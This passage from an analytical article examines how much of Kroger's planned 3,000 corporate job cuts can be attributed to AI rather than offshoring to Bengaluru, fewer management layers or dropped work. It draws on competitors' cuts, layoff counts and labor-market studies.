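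Kroger's Ralphs chain is based in California, so the law could cover some of its office staff for roughly the last three-quarters of the three-year plan, but it will not help employees in Cincinnati.

Only Congress could set a national rule, and it has not passed one. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in 2025, would require companies and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor for a public report. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. In July a bipartisan pair of senators was still pressing for better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Experts told Roll Call that AI's biggest effect might be to change the tasks people do at work rather than to cause mass unemployment.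 Reports that cover only layoffs would miss much of that change.

Senator Ron Wyden took a different approach in October with a bill to double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Nobody would have to show why a job disappeared. But the longer benefits would start only if the unemployment rate jumped, so someone Kroger lays off in an otherwise healthy job market would not get them.

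### The reaction in late November

Most October headlines were about AI, but the loudest criticism came six weeks later and was about Kroger's hiring in India. Sunil's article reported the first layoff notices alongside Kroger's job advertisements in Bengaluru, and on 25 November Miller of Fox News reported "strong blowback" on social media. The New York Post also covered the hiring.

A 2016 Pew Research Center survey, which Sunil cites, helps explain why moving work to India caused more anger than AI. In the survey, 80% of Americans said that moving jobs to other countries hurts American workers, while 50% said so of automation. Opinions of automation may well have worsened in the ten years since. But if the gap persists, a company that is both moving work abroad and automating it has a reason to talk about technology rather than offshoring.

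Kroger is also more exposed to this criticism than many companies that hire in India, because it sells to the general public and calls itself "America's favorite grocer". Sunil quotes unnamed critics who called the Indian center "a risky move" that could "alienate customers". There is no evidence yet that it has, but Kroger's latest sales figures cover a quarter that ended before the criticism began. Angry posts are a poor guide to shopping habits, since people who complain online may never have shopped at Kroger, or may keep going because it is the nearest store.

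Much less is known about the reaction in Cincinnati, where the mayor does not appear to have commented publicly. If the layoffs there require a WARN notice, the city's chief elected official must receive one, so the city government could learn more than Kroger has told the public. Kroger's unions mainly represent people in stores, warehouses and plants, so most of the affected office staff probably have no union to bargain over severance or challenge a missing notice.

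In a statement on 24 November, Kroger defended the layoffs as a way to "lower prices and improve the shopping experience". The statement did not mention India, so it left unclear whether any of the people who had just received notices were losing their work to the new center.

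## How much of the cut can be attributed to AI

No public evidence ties any of the 3,000 jobs to a particular AI system. AI could still account for a few hundred of them, and perhaps close to a thousand if it improves quickly, but Kroger's other changes could explain most of the cut. This estimate counts a job as lost to AI only if AI takes over the work and Kroger would otherwise have kept the job. The first condition is fairly easy to check, but the second is much harder because it depends on what Kroger would have done without the software.

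### Four ways a job can disappear

Kroger can cut corporate jobs by having AI do the work, moving the work abroad, removing a layer of managers, or no longer doing the work. Each would leave different evidence.

| What happens | Evidence it would leave | What is public about Kroger |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | A tool in regular use before the job ends, and the same output from fewer people | Plans for AI agents in business processes, but no office tool with published results |
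| The work moves abroad | Hiring abroad that matches the jobs cut at home | Nearly 30 job titles advertised in Bengaluru, and expected savings from "moving the work" |
| A management layer goes | Larger teams and fewer levels on the organization chart | Foran's complaint about layers, but no chart or team sizes |
| Kroger drops the work | Canceled projects and closed sites | Projects dropped in 2025, three automated warehouses and about 60 stores closed or closing |

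The evidence is clearest for relocation. Kroger's finance chief described it to investors, and the company is hiring in Bengaluru for work that its US offices also do. But nobody outside Kroger can match specific openings in India to specific layoffs in Cincinnati.

The evidence that AI explains the cut is much weaker. Ehsan reports that Kroger expects AI to improve execution and cut duplicated work, but has not said AI will replace specific roles. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that a plan that doesn't specify which work will be redesigned "looks a lot like plain cost cutting". Kroger's public plan doesn't specify this, but the company may have a detailed internal list that it would have little reason to publish.

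Foran has wanted fewer layers since at least June. Retail TouchPoints' *Kroger CEO Greg Foran Details Grocer’s Growth Strategy* (2026) lists his three immediate priorities at the time as lower operating costs, a faster organization and a smaller gap between Kroger's best and worst stores. None of these depends on AI. But a stated intention is weaker evidence than a change in the organization chart, which employees could check from year to year.

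Work that a company stops doing is easy to overlook because no one takes it over. Silverstein reports that Kroger plans to rely less on promotions. For each promotion, office staff have to negotiate the supplier's contribution, enter the discount in the pricing system, order the signs and later collect the supplier's money. If Kroger runs fewer promotions, it needs fewer people for these tasks, with or without AI. The closed stores and warehouses also no longer need planning. However, Grocery Dive reports that Kroger expected to open 30% more new stores in 2026 than in 2025 and to enter two new regions, which adds work for its real estate and planning staff.

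### Why the causes overlap

Suppose ten analysts and one manager in Cincinnati plan promotions. Kroger halves the number of promotions, introduces an AI tool that lets three people do the work of five, moves the remaining work to Bengaluru, and puts the new team under an existing manager. Cincinnati loses 11 jobs and Bengaluru gains three.

As with the invoice clerks, the number of job losses attributed to AI depends on the order of the steps, even though the final team is the same. If Kroger reduces the promotions before it introduces the tool, five analysts lose their jobs because there is less work, two lose theirs because of AI, and three lose theirs because of the move. If the tool comes first, four lose their jobs because of AI, three because of the cut in promotions, and three because of the move.

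How many of the lost jobs to attribute to AI depends on what Kroger would have done without it, which only someone who knows the company's plans can say. If Kroger would have moved the team anyway, Cincinnati lost no jobs to AI. If it would only have halved the promotions, Cincinnati lost the other five analyst jobs to AI and the move together, and it is still unclear how to divide those five between the two causes.

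Weak sales make AI's share of the cut even harder to determine. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Suppose new software makes 30 of Kroger's clerks unnecessary, but managers keep them until sales growth stalls. Kroger would still need the clerks without the software, and it would have put off the layoffs without the slowdown, so both are causes of all 30 job losses. Adding the jobs "due to AI" to the jobs "due to weak sales" would count each loss twice and give 60.

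Kroger has not published a breakdown of the 3,000 job cuts by cause, and it may not have one. Payroll records show that a job ended, but not whether it would have been kept under a different plan. Much of the plan also has not been carried out, so Kroger may not yet know which jobs AI can take over.

### Reasons to overstate AI or to hide it

Companies have an incentive to credit AI for ordinary cost-cutting, because doing so suggests that the business is becoming more efficient rather than struggling with weak sales. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks, that reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labor together on their earnings calls with investors.

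Kroger had an ordinary reason to cut costs. Its sales growth had fallen from 3.4% to 0.2% in a year, and it was losing customers to competitors. "The result is, we lost share. We own that," Foran told investors, as Ehsan reports.

But there is little sign that Kroger itself exaggerated AI's role in the October cut. The strongest claims came from other people. The day after the memo, *Kroger To Cut 37% Of Corporate Jobs* (McIntyre, 2026) called the layoffs "another AI win" and said the company was pointing directly at AI as the reason. *Kroger Cuts 3,000 Corporate Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (Blake, 2026) said Kroger tied the restructuring directly to AI adoption. The quoted parts of Foran's memo support neither claim.

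A company may also play down AI's part in job cuts, because employees and customers may resent the company for replacing people with software. New York's layoff notices may be an example, since no employer had cited AI in them. Kroger's wording would fit this motive. Its executives named AI when they described their efficiency plans to investors in June and October, while the quoted parts of the memo and the spokesperson's November statement referred to "technology".

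One would also expect that difference if Kroger wanted to impress investors, so it does not show which motive mattered more. Talk of technology may also have drawn attention away from relocation, which Miller reports angered people in November.

Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that even where AI has not replaced a job, the money for that job has gone to AI, Lichtenberg reports. Such a layoff would not meet the definition used here, because AI did not take over the work. The argument is more convincing for technology companies that are building data centers than for Kroger, which has promised its savings mainly to shoppers and stores. Kroger is also spending more on AI, but it has not said how much.

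### Comparing the plan with the 2025 cuts

Kroger's past job cuts are better evidence of AI's role than the wording of its announcements. The plan to cut 3,000 jobs over three years averages about 1,000 a year. In 2025 Kroger cut up to 1,400 office jobs, nearly 1,000 of them in August alone, and did not cite AI as a reason for any of them. The new plan would therefore cut jobs no faster than Kroger did in 2025 by reorganizing and dropping projects.

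The 2025 cuts removed about 15% of an estimated 9,600 corporate jobs. If the new cuts are spread evenly over three years, they would remove 12% of the remaining corporate jobs in the first year, 14% in the second and 16% in the third. A company usually cuts the least useful work first, so each further cut should be harder. Part of the 2025 total was also a one-time backlog from the two years Kroger spent waiting to merge with Albertsons.

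Kroger therefore probably needs some way to save labor that it did not use in 2025. AI is one candidate, since it became much more capable between the August 2025 layoffs and the October 2026 memo. But in that period Kroger also hired a chief executive from outside and began work on the Bengaluru center, and its sales growth nearly stopped. Any of these changes could explain why it planned a larger cut. Because they happened at about the same time, comparing the two years cannot separate their effects.

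### Office cuts at Walmart, Target and Amazon

Three of Kroger's competitors made large office cuts in 2025 and early 2026, and they gave similar reasons.

| Company | Announced | Jobs | Share of office staff | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | May 2025 | About 1,500 | Not disclosed | Simpler teams and faster decisions |
| Target | October 2025 | About 1,800 | About 8% | Too many layers and overlapping work |
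| Amazon | October 2025 and January 2026 | About 30,000 | About 9% | Fewer layers and less bureaucracy |
| Kroger | October 2026 | About 3,000 | About 37%, over three years | Layers, handoffs, overhead and technology |

Amazon's case shows that the first explanation for layoffs can be unreliable. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, announced 14,000 of the cuts on 28 October 2025 in a message that called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Many readers concluded that AI had caused the layoffs. Two days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed the company's culture and the layers of management it had added as it grew.

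Jassy was speaking to investors when he played down AI. An executive trying to use AI to please them would be expected to do the opposite. He may have been correcting the record, or he may have wanted to calm his staff, who would also read his remarks. In June 2025 he had told employees that he expected AI to shrink Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. The two statements are compatible, because a company can expect AI to replace jobs later and still make its current cuts for other reasons. The same could be true of Kroger.

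Target's explanation is the closest to Kroger's. Michael Fiddelke, its incoming chief executive, told staff that layers and overlapping work had slowed decisions. Target had also been struggling to increase its sales. About 800 of the 1,800 jobs it eliminated were vacant, so it laid off about 1,000 people. If Kroger's 3,000 cuts also include vacant jobs, it will lay off fewer than 3,000 people.

Walmart's cuts included technology staff, as Kroger's August 2025 cuts appear to have done. Walmart's chief executive at the time, Doug McMillon, said in September 2025 that AI would change "literally every job", but the company expected to keep its total workforce at about 2.1 million for the next three years. It could still have fewer office jobs under that forecast, since most of its employees work in stores and warehouses.

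These examples make Kroger's complaint about layers more believable, since other large retailers found similar problems. They also suggest that layers alone do not explain a cut of this size. Target and Amazon each cut less than a tenth of their office staff, while Kroger plans to cut more than a third. Even spread over three years, Kroger would cut a larger share each year than Target did in its one round.

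Moving work to India could explain much of the difference. Target, Walmart and Amazon had large offices there long before they made their cuts. Kroger is only now building one, so it can still make the large one-time shift of work that its competitors made years ago. Kroger is unlikely to be using AI so much more effectively than Amazon that AI alone would explain the difference.

### Counts of layoffs blamed on AI

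Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs linked to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, including only those that a company announced and attributed to AI. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the bank has not shown how it compiles the count, so outsiders cannot check which announcements it includes.

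The total averages about 5,000 layoffs a month. US employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so AI accounts for about 0.3% of layoffs by this measure. The true share is higher if many companies replace people with AI without announcing it. Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June 2026. Unlike the count, that estimate can include jobs that companies never filled, but it depends on assumptions about how employment would have grown without AI.

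Challenger, Gray & Christmas has published a similar count since 2023. Its total reached 214,218 in November 2026, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Through October it was about 193,000, fairly close to Goldman's figure. Both counts depend on what employers announce, so their similarity does not show that either is right about causes.

Neither count can have included all 3,000 Kroger jobs under AI in October, the month of the memo, though most headlines tied the layoff to AI. Challenger's AI total for that month was 1,265, and Goldman's was about 1,200. Challenger may have recorded the cut under another reason, such as restructuring, or in a different month.

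The totals can change quickly. In November, the latest month reported, employers announced 75,321 job cuts, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 28% of the cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The number attributed to AI rose from 1,265 to 20,992.

The 16-fold jump in AI-attributed cuts from October to November reflects which companies happened to make announcements, not an equal improvement in AI's ability to do office work. Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company also based in Cincinnati, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Automation is central to that plan, and makers of consumer products led all industries that month with 16,807 cuts. If Challenger counted the whole plan at once, its November figure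 includes jobs that will exist for years. May and November account for 42% of the year's AI-attributed cuts.

In the first 11 months of 2026, cuts attributed to AI rose 160% from a year earlier, while all announced cuts fell 41%. AI may have become a more important cause of layoffs, or employers may have become more willing to name it, and these figures can't distinguish between the two.

Counts based on the reasons companies give for job cuts can also overstate AI's effect at some companies and understate it at others. For example, one company might lose a large customer, lay off 500 people and say AI was the reason, while a company in another industry introduces AI agents and leaves 500 jobs vacant over the next two years as people retire. A count of announcements would record 500 jobs lost to AI at the first company and none at the second, when the reverse is true. The total would be right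 by accident, but the losses would be recorded in the wrong industry, and in practice the two errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

Many layoffs, including Kroger's, have several causes. To measure the effect of AI, researchers need to estimate how many people would have had jobs without it. They can't get that number from a company's announcement, even an honest one.

### Studies of jobs exposed to AI

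Economists try to estimate AI's effect on employment by comparing jobs in which AI can do much of the work with jobs in which it can do little. Faisal reports that an August 2026 study from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. A 2025 study from the same lab, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a relative decline of 13%.

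The 2025 study used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers who were more and less exposed to AI within the same firms. If a retailer with falling sales cut 10% of its young staff in every occupation, this comparison would show no effect of AI, because both groups would have lost jobs at the same rate. If it cut 20% of its young programmers but only 5% of its young store assistants, the difference of 15 percentage points might be due to AI.

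This method accounts for weak sales much better than a count of press releases does, but it does not rule out every other cause. Programming and customer service are exposed to AI, but they are also easy to move abroad. A retailer that sent its programming to India would produce the same pattern. The studies rate occupations by what AI could do in them and do not measure whether each employer used it.

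The results also apply to only part of Kroger's office staff. The 2025 study found the decline among young workers, while employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. That looks more like companies hiring fewer beginners than dismissing experienced staff. Kroger's plan to remove layers would mainly affect managers, few of whom are under 26. If AI is an important cause of the cuts, a clearer sign should be Kroger hiring fewer junior analysts and programmers.

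Other researchers have found very little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In 2025, they reported no significant effect of AI chatbots on either, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The Yale Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. Both studies use data from before the more capable agents of 2026, and an average across a whole workforce can hide losses among young people.

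More recent evidence suggests that the effect is growing but still concentrated. According to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), Goldman reported in August 2026 that AI was clearly holding back hiring, but only in "a narrow set of industries and workers". The bank's December report lists marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and its memo from late October adds finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* that the data did not show AI replacing workers "en masse".

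Goldman also found that, outside manufacturing, payrolls grew more slowly in the parts of the economy that used more AI. The relationship is statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the slower growth. Technology companies were early users of AI and also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of their weak hiring since then may be a correction for that earlier growth.

Kroger employs people in several of the fields on Goldman's list, including marketing, technology and finance, so the national evidence makes some AI-related job losses in its offices plausible. But that evidence does not support the idea that AI alone would remove more than a third of a large company's office jobs.

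### A rough estimate for Kroger

By the earlier estimate, a 15% productivity gain, like the one among customer-support agents, would let Kroger do without about 1,070 people if it turned every saved hour into a lower headcount. The next calculation starts from that estimate and assumes that some of the jobs AI could replace would have disappeared anyway, because Kroger would have moved the work, dropped it or merged the teams. It puts that share at half, which is an invented figure.

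| Extra output per hour with AI | Jobs AI could replace | Jobs lost only because of AI | Share of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 390 | 195 | 7% |
| 15% | 1,070 | 535 | 18% |
| 30% | 1,892 | 946 | 32% |

The first two rows better reflect what companies had measured by 2025. Their figures may still be too high, because companies rarely turn every saved hour into a smaller payroll. Wilkins cites a report by ActivTrak, a workplace analytics company, that found people who use AI at work spend 90 minutes more a day working than people who don't. This does not show that AI lengthened their day, since busy people may be quicker to adopt it, but it suggests that workers with AI tools do not necessarily run out of work.

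The 30% row allows for the stronger AI agents of late 2026 and for further progress by 2029. AI could account for more of the cut if it took over whole processes and Kroger would otherwise have kept those jobs in the United States. The Bengaluru center makes it less likely that Kroger would have kept routine finance and supply chain work there, since that work is easy to move as well as easy to automate.

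AI's share of the cuts will probably rise as the plan goes on. Kroger sent the first notices two months after it presented its AI strategy, which left little time to introduce new agents, test them and reassign the work. Older tools may have played a part, but Kroger probably cut most of the jobs in that first round for other reasons. By 2029 it will have had three years to use AI in its offices and will have fewer surplus layers to remove.
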